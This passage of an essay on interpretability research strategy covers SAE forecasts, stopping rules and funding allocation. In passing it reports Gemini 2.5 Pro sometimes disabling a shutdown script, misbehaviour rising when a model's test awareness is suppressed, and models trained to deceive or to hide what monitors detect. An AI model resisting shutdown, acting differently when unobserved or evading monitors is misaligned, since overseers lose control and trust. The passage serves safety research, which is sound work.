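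But they gave no probability or deadline, and a problem's neglect is a reason to fund it whether or not its rivals will fail. Their example of an unmet goal was finding a function that someone else had hidden in a network. Three of four teams did something very close to that in Anthropic's 2025 audit, though SAEs were only one of their tools. On the other side, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. Hendrycks was early and largely right about complete reverse-engineering, but "entirely foreseeable" is too strong for the field as a whole.

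### Casper's forecasts

Forecasts with numbers are easier to check. On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, and he graded them when the paper came out later that month. The full wording is still available in a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, titled *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

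| What the paper would include | Casper's probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether latents look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Changing the model's behaviour through hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats LoRA | 20% | No |
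| Using an SAE to block abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs without training for it | 15% | No |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| Fixing a new fault that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model's behaviour | 5% | No |

In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) scored the paper on a list of things he had thought it might do. Each thing it did earned 1 − p points and each thing it didn't do earned −p, where p was the probability he had assigned to that thing. The total was −0.74, because the paper did three of the things and he had expected 3.74. The score therefore measures how the paper compared with his expectations, not how well he forecast. He concluded that the paper had underperformed. That is a little harsh, because his probabilities implied a 33% chance that the paper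 would do none of the seven less likely things, if those were independent.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is a better measure of the forecaster. Casper scored 0.022, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. However, he had noted in advance that the first three items had appeared in earlier interpretability work. Anyone who had predicted that the paper would repeat only what earlier papers had done would have scored 0.

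The Manifold question was whether at least eight of the ten would happen within a year, for a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The market probability was 16% in an earlier snapshot, and the question resolved to "no" in June 2025. This is weak evidence, because the question would still have resolved to "no" with four more successes.

Later in 2024, Casper made eight predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, this time requiring each use to compete with simpler methods. He put the chance of fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data at 60%, and each of the others at 10–20%. DeepMind's report of March 2025 contained none of the eight, so it would score −1.65 points under his rule. But Anthropic had also published work on SAEs before then, so it isn't clear which paper should count. A fixed date would have avoided this problem.

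Larger forecasts have yet to be resolved. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Nobody will be able to judge his forecast in 2035 unless someone first specifies which faults the scan must find and how often it must find them.

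## Stopping rules for a single project

Researchers may need decades to learn whether a method was worth pursuing, but a team has to decide within weeks or months whether to continue a project. Stopping can be right even if the method later succeeds, because the team may have had something better to do. With a stopping rule, the team makes part of this decision in advance by stating what the project has to show and by when.

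### DeepMind's two weeks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the Google DeepMind interpretability team's own practice. That practice grew partly out of the team's work on SAEs, which in early 2024 mostly aimed to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda admits that he learned little from six months of this work. Reconstruction error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more once it used SAEs for specific tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

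The team now starts most projects with a long-term goal and a proxy task that it can measure on today's models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. A proxy is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

They then spend a few days on simple methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had caused the behaviour. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always allowed the shutdown, so they ended the investigation.

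Other projects start from curiosity, without a task. For these, Google DeepMind recommends a time-box:

1. Fix the length in advance. The team aims to see signs of life within two weeks.
2. Every few days, ask what the project has found and whether it has become a dead end.
3. At the end, review the project, ideally with somebody who isn't working on it, and look for a proxy task that the findings help with. It's fine to choose the task afterwards.
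4. If there is no such task, move on. A team that still wants to continue should set a time limit for the extension, and should not extend a second time.

The proxy task can be as simple as correctly predicting what an intervention will do, but the result should not depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, a steering vector that changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is stronger evidence than a plausible label on a latent with some causal effect.

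The team allows more than two weeks when experiments are slow or expensive, such as when developing new architectures. It describes the limit as a check-in, after which researchers may continue if they have ideas left or see progress, as long as they decide to do so consciously. They can also keep the problem and spend the next two weeks on a different approach.

### Tasks at the end

According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. One of his team's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays by default. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to track this character. They set themselves tasks only after that, such as using the direction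 to make a model harder to manipulate. The resulting paper, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), reports that models can drift away from the character both in some ordinary conversations and when users deliberately push them to.

A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended that project after four weeks, possibly before the discovery. DeepMind's team accepts the exception but doubts many others can copy it. Lindsey's team is often among the first to study a new model's internals, when there is plenty left to find, and it has unusually good judgment about which leads to follow. Most researchers can check whether they are early to a model, but it is harder for them to check their own judgment, since people usually think their own leads are promising.

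Sometimes a team also has to avoid optimising for the final measure. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, Lindsey's team found that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised its rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. That figure would have meant little if the researchers had picked the steering vector that produced the most misbehaviour, so they could safely optimise only for suppressing the awareness.

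### How much a failure should change the odds

Suppose a team thinks a method is equally likely to be fixable or doomed for its claim. A fixable method fails a given test with probability 0.7, because it still needs repairs. A doomed one fails with probability 0.95, since it occasionally passes by luck. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

P(doomed) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.58

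Each further independent failure multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36. Five failures make them about 4.6 to 1, a probability of 82%. A single pass divides the odds by 0.3/0.05, or 6, which cancels nearly six failures.

The same figures show what a team risks by stopping after a set number of failures in a row.

| Stop after | Chance that a dropped method is doomed | Share of fixable methods dropped | Share of doomed methods that pass a test first |
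|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 58% | 70% | 5% |
| 2 failures | 65% | 49% | 10% |
| 3 failures | 71% | 34% | 14% |
| 5 failures | 82% | 17% | 23% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why a better test is more useful than extra tests. If a fixable method failed only 20% of the time, one failure would raise the chance that the method is doomed to 83%, slightly higher than the chance after five failures in the example above.

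The 82% also assumes that the five tests fail independently. Suppose instead that they all use one SAE, which has a 40% chance of being so badly trained that every test fails whatever the merits of the method. To keep the overall failure rates at 0.7 and 0.95, a test on a well-trained SAE must fail with probability 0.5 if the method is fixable and about 0.917 if it is doomed. The chance of five failures is then

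fixable: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.42

doomed: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.917⁵ ≈ 0.79

The probability that the method is doomed is now only 65%, so five failures on one SAE are about as much evidence as two independent failures. More tests on the same SAE can't raise this probability, because a longer run of failures increasingly suggests that the SAE is bad. Testing the method on a second SAE, trained with a new seed and different data, would be more informative.

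Shared data or a shared training schedule can cause the same problem. For example, the undertrained toy network that Bal studied gave impossible results at two levels of sparsity. Undertraining caused both results, though they looked like two separate findings.

A test may also be unable to detect success. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined SAE latents that were often active just before a particular word, and tested whether removing a latent harmed a model's predictions of that word more than its other predictions. Of 405 latents, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of similar latents associated with other words. The paper then ran the test on directions calculated to influence the word. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller of two models, but in the larger one, removing such a direction often had the wrong effect, so a latent's failure there is weak evidence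 against it. A team should check that its test can detect a known success before counting failures.

### The cost of going on

Even an 82% chance that a method is doomed doesn't settle whether to stop. Let F be the chance that the method is fixable, s the chance that a fixable method succeeds in the next period, V the value of success, and C the cost of the period, including the other work the team gives up. Continuing is worthwhile if

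F × s × V > C

If s is 0.3 and each attempt takes two weeks, success has to be worth at least 13 weeks' work to justify the first attempt, when F is 0.5, and about 37 weeks' work to justify another after five independent failures. A team could therefore sensibly continue with a method that is probably doomed if success would be worth a year's work, and drop a more promising one if success would save only a month. The formula doesn't include time already spent.

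This leaves out what the team learns from a failed period. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of scientific labs, used simulations to estimate that the labs would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations if they had not explored. That is a reason to try uncertain ideas, but not necessarily to stay with one, since a team may learn more from a new idea than from a sixth test of an old one.

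### Which step to do first

A project costs less to stop if its likely failures come early. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt writes in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* that he used to do the easy parts of a project first. He would then often find that the hard part was impossible, which made the rest useless. He now starts with the steps that settle the most uncertainty per unit of time. If a step takes time T and succeeds with probability p, and a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment during the work, its failure rate is

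r = ln(1/p) / T

In one of his examples, an easy step takes half an hour and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Their rates are 0.21 and 0.23 per hour, so the hard step should come first by a small margin. If failures become visible only at the end of a step, the easy one should come first, because doing it first saves 24 minutes on average (10% of four hours), while doing the hard one first saves 18 (60% of half an hour).

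The differences in an SAE project are usually larger. Suppose training a new SAE takes five days and has an 80% chance of working, while running a simple baseline takes half a day and has a 50% chance of showing that an SAE could add nothing. The baseline's rate is about 30 times higher. If the baseline were as strong as the probe in DeepMind's test on harmful requests, the team would know before training any SAE that an SAE couldn't beat it.

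Steinhardt also suggests measuring a ceiling by replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats. If the project still fails, there is no point in building the real component. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) describes another quick check. Before testing interventions on a pair of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers checked whether the SAE's reconstructions left the model's predictions nearly unchanged. The model answered 125 of 128 prompts correctly, but the reconstructions changed its predictions by more than the allowed limit on all of them, so the pair did not qualify for the main comparison.

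When an experiment fails, Steinhardt asks why, because a single experiment may cover only a thousandth of the ways to carry out an idea. He once spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, although he could have seen this from the first couple of weeks' results. He wants a solid argument before he rules out an idea. That standard is right for calling a method doomed but too strict for stopping a project, since a team can run out of time without learning why its experiments failed.

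### Thresholds set in advance

A team that chooses its standard for success after seeing the results can usually find one it meets. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set theirs beforehand in *HiPACE*. They had derived a formula for the sparsity penalty at which an SAE should merge related concepts, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", into one "fruit" direction. To test it on a real SAE, they took 50 families of nouns and measured how far the words in each family shared the same most active latent. Families with a higher calculated penalty should have shared less. The team had written down that only a correlation of −0.6 or lower would count as success, and they found +0.41.

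This probably happened because small families score higher on this measure whatever the SAE has learned, and the formula also gives them a higher penalty. Without a written threshold, the team could have quietly swapped the measure. Instead, they reported that their prediction had failed and developed a new measure from the latents' directions, so readers can see how the claim changed. They settled the new measure's definition before applying it to new families, where it gave −0.605 in one layer and −0.914 in another. These results don't confirm the original prediction, because the new measure ignores which latents are active, and the team used the first set of families to choose a different version of it for each layer.

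A threshold is useful only if the claim could fail to meet it. McCann set four thresholds for an account of how a small network works, but acknowledges that the account was almost certain to meet three of them. It missed the demanding one, with an error 1.74 times the limit.

It also helps to decide in advance what will follow from each result. For *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers drafted a conclusion for every outcome before collecting data. Their first three tests all failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third verdict to pass and fail, for experiments that couldn't decide the question, and requires a statement of what would let them decide it. Such rules can hold researchers to conclusions they don't want. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*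 (2026) reports two verdicts, both written in advance, that its researchers would have preferred to avoid.

A project with a written rule can still adapt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lets researchers specify changes in advance, such as using harder questions if a pilot's accuracy exceeds 90%. But a team that keeps its own records can prove little about its independence, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) concedes. One of that paper's rules entered the team's files a minute before the first result. Giving an outside reviewer a copy of the rule would be more convincing.

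### A sample rule for a sparse autoencoder

Suppose a team wants to know whether an SAE helps an AI agent find hidden behaviours in language models. In the audits described earlier, SAEs helped little, but the agent also ignored good leads. The team has several dozen models with planted behaviours and sets half of them aside. It decides that an SAE is worth using only if it beats the best simple tool by at least 10 percentage points.

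| Working days | Step | Continue if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Run the agent with the best simple tool, then with a cheating "SAE", a list of 50 concepts that includes the hidden behaviour | The cheating version leads by at least 10 points | Stop, because even an excellent SAE wouldn't help this agent enough |
| 3 | Replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions | Predictions stay within a preset limit on 90% of prompts | Replace the SAE once, and draw no conclusion about the method |
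| 4–9 | Run the agent with the real SAE | The team has results for every model | Count the result as undecided |
| 10 | Review the results with an outsider | The verdict is a pass | See below |

The verdict depends on the SAE's lead over the best simple tool and its 95% confidence interval:

- **Pass:** the lead is at least 10 points and the interval excludes zero. The team repeats the test on the models it set aside before claiming success.
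- **Fail:** the whole interval is below 10 points.
- **Undecided:** any other result. The team writes down what would settle the question.

To calculate the interval, the team should resample models rather than single runs, because repeated runs on one model share its quirks.

After a failed or undecided result, the team may take one two-week extension, but only if it can name a likely fault and a way to fix it. The team must train an SAE with a new seed and new data, then test it on the models set aside earlier, using the same threshold. If the SAE misses the threshold again, the project ends. By the earlier figures, the method is only 65% likely to be doomed after two independent failures, so the team should report that the claim failed for these SAEs and this agent. Another team with a more capable agent would still have good reason to try.

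### Proxies that drift from the goal

One objection to all such rules is that a team can get better at its proxy task without getting closer to its goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model writes that it should lie. Such a detector could do well on a benchmark but miss any model that deceives people more carefully. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the data researchers use to score explanations of neurons and latents, where a scorer can use structural shortcuts instead of reading the explanation.

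DeepMind's team advises researchers to attack their own proxies regularly and replace those that no longer track the goal, but doesn't specify who should do this or when. A stopping rule could have the outside reviewer try, at each review, to describe how the score could rise without progress toward the goal. In the sample project, for example, planting a behaviour might leave traces that a natural fault wouldn't. The team could also keep a second proxy task that it uses only at reviews. If scores rise on the first task but not on the second, the first probably no longer tracks the goal.

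*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, makes a more basic objection. Methods that look inside a model take extra work, yet researchers judge them against simpler methods that don't. The post argues that the projects that survive will be those that improve a metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. DeepMind replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to find a hidden goal or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. When understanding is the aim, the team also cares less about beating other methods than about making correct, nontrivial predictions. This is a good answer for explanations that already make predictions, but it doesn't help with work that is too early to make any.

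### Slow work

Some important research may need years before it makes testable predictions. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to forecast the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and having to consider only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that part of the field should do it. But the team thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that more of them persist too long than give up too early.

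The team offers no data for that last judgment, and the success of *The Assistant Axis* isn't evidence against it unless we know how many similar explorations found nothing. The table of failures supports the commenter's worry, since stopping after two failures drops about half of all fixable methods. A team can reduce this loss by choosing a longer period in advance when experiments are slow, and by accepting partial results, such as a correct prediction about a small network, as signs of life. Having several teams try a method also helps. If five teams tried the same fixable method independently and each stopped after two failures, the chance that all five would drop it is only about 3%. That chance would be much higher if they all used the same public SAE, or if four of them stopped because they had read about the first team's failure.

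## Dividing effort between methods

A stopping rule lets a team decide when to drop a method, but a funder who supports ten teams has to decide how many of them should work on it. The funder may want fewer teams on even a good method, because the choice depends on how much one more researcher would add there compared with somewhere else.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority within their own team. They also speculated that the whole field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. The large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability, which no longer looked likely after several groups got poor results.

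The team kept SAEs as a tool and still wanted other people to study why they fail and how to train them with less compute. The team itself planned to move to three other topics: model diffing, which compares the insides of two versions of a model, such as before and after extra training; models that researchers deliberately train to deceive, so that they can study deception; and "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The team didn't need to know whether SAEs are fixable or doomed to make this plan, and it could imagine returning to them if somebody made significant progress on their core problems or if it found an especially important and tractable question about them.

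### When a good method has too many researchers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, worked out when a scientific community should split up even though everyone agrees which method is better. Suppose a method would succeed with probability p if it had unlimited researchers. With n researchers, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

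For example, a field might have 20 researchers and two methods, at most one of which can work. Method A has p = 0.5, method B has p = 0.2, and k is 0.1 for both.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 43.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 46.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 44.2% |
| 0 | 20 | 17.3% |

A is much better than B, but the best split still puts a quarter of the researchers on B, because the twentieth researcher on A adds only 0.7 percentage points, while the first on B adds 1.9. If there were only ten researchers, all of them should work on A. So if the field consists of two teams of ten that decide separately, each has good reason to choose A, and nobody works on B.

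Kitcher thought ambition might help divide researchers between methods. If the researchers on a successful method share the credit equally, a crowded method becomes less attractive and some people leave it for the rival. This doesn't always work. In the example, a researcher on A has a 2.2% chance of the credit and would have a 1.9% chance alone on B, so everybody stays. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of researchers. One person switching to such a method achieves very little, so the field depends on people who can move a whole group at once, such as the head of a laboratory.

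The numbers here are invented, and nobody knows p or k for SAEs. SAE designs released between late 2023 and late 2024 barely improved probing, which is some indirect evidence that another person working on the same kind of redesign would add little. It is weaker evidence about what someone would add by trying a different objective or looking for a new use.

### Keeping a rival alive for a while

In the early 1950s, doctors explained stomach ulcers by either too much acid or bacteria. Then a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

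The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses this case to show how a community can go wrong even when its members behave reasonably. In his model, simulated scientists choose between two methods. Each works on whichever currently looks better, based on their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Communities did better when scientists saw fewer of one another's results, or when they started with very firm opinions. But when Zollman combined the two, the scientists never agreed, even after the evidence was good enough. He therefore recommends temporary diversity. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) also warns that anything that keeps rival methods in use can do harm by delaying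 agreement on one that works.

The negative results on SAEs are less fragile than the ulcer study, because several groups found them on different tasks. However, many of those groups worked with Google's Gemma models, so a fault in the SAEs for those models could have affected several of the results. A funder who worries about this could pay a small group to train its own SAEs on other models and set a date for reviewing the results.

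### What an uncertain method is worth

The Gittins index measures the value of trying something uncertain. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) explain it as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

Suppose a new method either always works or never does, with equal probability, and one trial shows which. A familiar method is certain to pay λ per trial. Each trial counts β times as much as the one before, where β is less than 1. Someone who tries the new method stays with it if it works and otherwise switches to the familiar one. The two choices are equally good when

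λ/(1 − β) = ½ × 1/(1 − β) + ½ × βλ/(1 − β)

which gives λ = 1/(2 − β). If β is 0.75, λ is 0.8. The new method pays only 0.5 on average, but it is worth as much as a certain 0.8, because a failure costs one trial while a success can be repeated.

One trial isn't enough to show how good a real method is, so the bonus is smaller, and it shrinks as evidence comes in. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces some of Gittins's values for β = 0.75. An option has an index of 0.62 after one success and one failure, 0.58 after two of each, and 0.56 after three of each, although the average is 0.5 every time. A funder offered a certain 0.6 should therefore still try the option with two results, but not the one with four.

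This theory fits a research field only loosely. The index applies to one person who tries one option at a time while the others stay the same. Interpretability researchers try many methods at once, and a neglected method can improve because somebody else releases a better model to study. The more useful lesson is that someone who thinks time is short should be less willing to explore. If later results count for much less, say β = 0.25, the new method in the first example is worth as much as a guaranteed 0.57 rather than 0.8.

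### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Time pressure is a large part of the debate over whether to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks. By late 2025, Google DeepMind's team had stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It thought the goal was far from achievable and that very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, so it preferred problems on which researchers can measure progress now. The team didn't ask everyone else to stop pursuing complete reverse-engineering, but it thinks an additional researcher should usually choose practical work.

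Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed. He also expects future AI to look very different from today's models, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

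Gao argues that ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanations predict, and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. As evidence of progress, he points out that the 2022 circuit for indirect objects contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. In OpenAI's sparse networks, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. He concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI trained those networks from scratch to be easy to interpret. He also concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

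One commenter replied to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Even a perfect answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter still wanted the field to include some ambitious work. Another commenter argued that practical methods may be limited, because training a model to avoid a warning signal may teach it to hide what the signal detects. That commenter would call a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI.

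AI researcher Richard Ngo, who made the comparison with Newton and Darwin described earlier, raises a concern broader than the choice of task. He thinks important discoveries often come from curiosity, and he worries that newer researchers may give up on a deep theory of intelligence before they know what aiming for one would be like. He directed most of this criticism at other parts of AI safety, which he considers less principled than pragmatic interpretability. Critics answered that most progress comes from small steps. The examples of Newton and Darwin are also subject to survivorship bias.

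Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), want the field to judge research by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. Their criteria are how precisely researchers describe an action and how well they have tested it. This is a demanding standard. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. But the paper doesn't require every project to be useful at once. It cites a 2021 finding that some layers of a language model behave like a memory of keys and values. That work proposed no specific action, so a funder who insisted on one might have turned it down, but it later guided methods for editing the facts a model has learned.

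Experiments can resolve some of these disagreements, such as whether ordinary large models contain small circuits and whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones. Gao thinks OpenAI's approach could be extended to part of an existing model. If that worked, DeepMind's team would have a reason to put more people on ambitious work. If careful attempts kept failing, Gao would have a reason to want fewer people on it.

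Interpretability experiments can't settle the disagreement about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it within three years and someone who expects it in fifteen could agree about every result in the field and still fund different projects, because only the second can wait ten years for an answer. People also have different goals. Finding one hidden fault before a model's release takes much less understanding than showing that the model has none, and some researchers value a theory of intelligence for its own sake. Funders can state their deadline and goal along with their choice of projects. They also have more than two options, since Barez and colleagues list six orientations for the field, including studying how abilities form during training and trying to have models explain themselves.

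### Signals that should move funding

Whatever the deadline, some results should change how many people work on a method. Each of the signals below bears on a different decision.

| Signal | If it appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Independent teams beat well-tuned baselines on a task where the method ought to win | Fund people to use the method on that kind of task | Keep a small group looking for such a task until a fixed date |
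| A team finds the cause of a failure, and a repair aimed at that cause works | Fund further work on the repair | Stop funding new variants that come without a diagnosis |
| A metric gives stable scores and ranks known good results above known bad ones | Fund competing designs and compare them | Fund a better metric first |
| The result holds on new models, with new seeds and data | Pay for shared tools, such as SAEs for each major open model | Treat it as a finding about one model |

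Someone other than a method's inventors needs to show that it beats a baseline, because the inventors know best how to make it succeed and may put less effort into its rivals. A method doesn't always have to win, though. Smith and colleagues would also have been encouraged if their SAE probe had nearly matched the ordinary probe while working in a clearly different way. That makes sense for safety monitoring, where two detectors that make different mistakes can be more useful together than either is alone.

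To fix a known flaw, the same team recommends projects that work out why it happens, change the method to address the cause and check that the flaw has shrunk. The team saw the Matryoshka SAE as a hopeful example. The later results on artificial data were mixed, which justifies funding more tests of that design but not yet building everything on it.

Metrics deserve early funding, because funders can't recognise a good repair without them. Chanin describes how researchers compare small changes to a design, keep whichever scores best and build the next design on it. If the scores are mostly noise, they work hard on changes that don't help and overlook some that do. In his audit, no quality metric separated SAEs as clearly and consistently as reconstruction error, which doesn't measure whether the latents mean anything. The most reliable quality metric, sae-probes, differs from the original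 probing test mainly in using many more datasets and fitting its probes more carefully. Researchers could copy both changes fairly easily, so better metrics may be among the best uses of extra money.

Whether a method works on new models matters most when researchers are considering a large, lasting commitment to it. Training and labelling a set of SAEs for a new model is expensive, and makes sense only if researchers can expect the methods that worked on the last model to work on this one. Orgad and colleagues include this kind of generalisation in their checklist, along with beating prompting and fine-tuning.

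### Does automated research make repairs cheaper?

If AI agents can try repairs using little time and compute, even a method with poor prospects may be worth pursuing. The best evidence for this is the experiment on artificial data described earlier, from *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. Training one SAE takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU, so 100 variants take about 33 hours. Bart Bussmann had set Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier. They found a different repair, which switches off any latent that doesn't help the reconstruction, and reached an F1 score of 0.989, compared with 0.97 in the later experiment.

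These repairs have not yet been shown to help on a language model. Claude's best-known improvement, an encoder that corrects its first estimate, seemed to fail there at its original setting, and at weaker settings its effect was hard to distinguish from noise. A proper test of one change can cost more than $1,000 because it takes several seeds and several levels of sparsity, so checking 100 variants could cost over $100,000. Even on the artificial data, where the latents became much better at activating at the right times, the average similarity between their directions and the true ones rose only from 0.78 to 0.84.

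Trying many variants also makes it more likely that the best score is due to luck. Suppose an agent tests 100 equally good SAEs on Targeted Probe Perturbation, where Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.021 between repeated runs. The best will typically score about 0.05 above the average by chance, on a benchmark where the average was only 0.094. In a discussion of the Claude experiment, a researcher who had automated the design of probes reported that a large early improvement had come from this kind of luck. His team noticed because it had kept separate data for the final test.

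Agents also misread results. In one of Claude's experiments, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, and Claude confidently concluded that the idea didn't work. If a person hadn't checked, that result would have counted as evidence against an untested repair.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses when they tested ten AI agents on using an existing SAE. Each agent received a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and had to find the latent that best matched it among 131,072 in a Gemma model. It could write its own test sentences to see which latents responded. The score averaged three measures: how prominent the latent was on relevant text, how well it separated relevant from irrelevant text, and how well it steered the model. The best agent scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for latents chosen by human experts. The best agents nearly matched the experts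 at separating texts (92.9 against 98.9) but were far behind on steering (31.5 against 57.8). The agents designed sensible comparisons but often misread the measurements. Agents built on generally stronger models tended to score higher, so the gap between agents and experts will probably narrow.

Circuit research shows the same split between running experiments and judging them. In *MechRL* (2026), an agent searches for circuits but doesn't interpret what each component does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gave an agent six circuit problems that people had already analysed. The agent's explanations seemed to agree with the human ones, but this agreement hid problems with the evaluation. Such explanations are open-ended, vary from run to run and often can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models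 with Agents* (2026) notes that verifying explanations still takes a lot of resources.

So far, automation has made it much cheaper to invent and run repairs where the right answer is known, but it has helped less with finding out whether they work on real models. A funder could therefore let agents search for repairs on several artificial datasets with different properties, and pay for language-model tests only of the repairs that help on most of them. The money saved on trying variants could go to those tests, run on data the agents have never seen.
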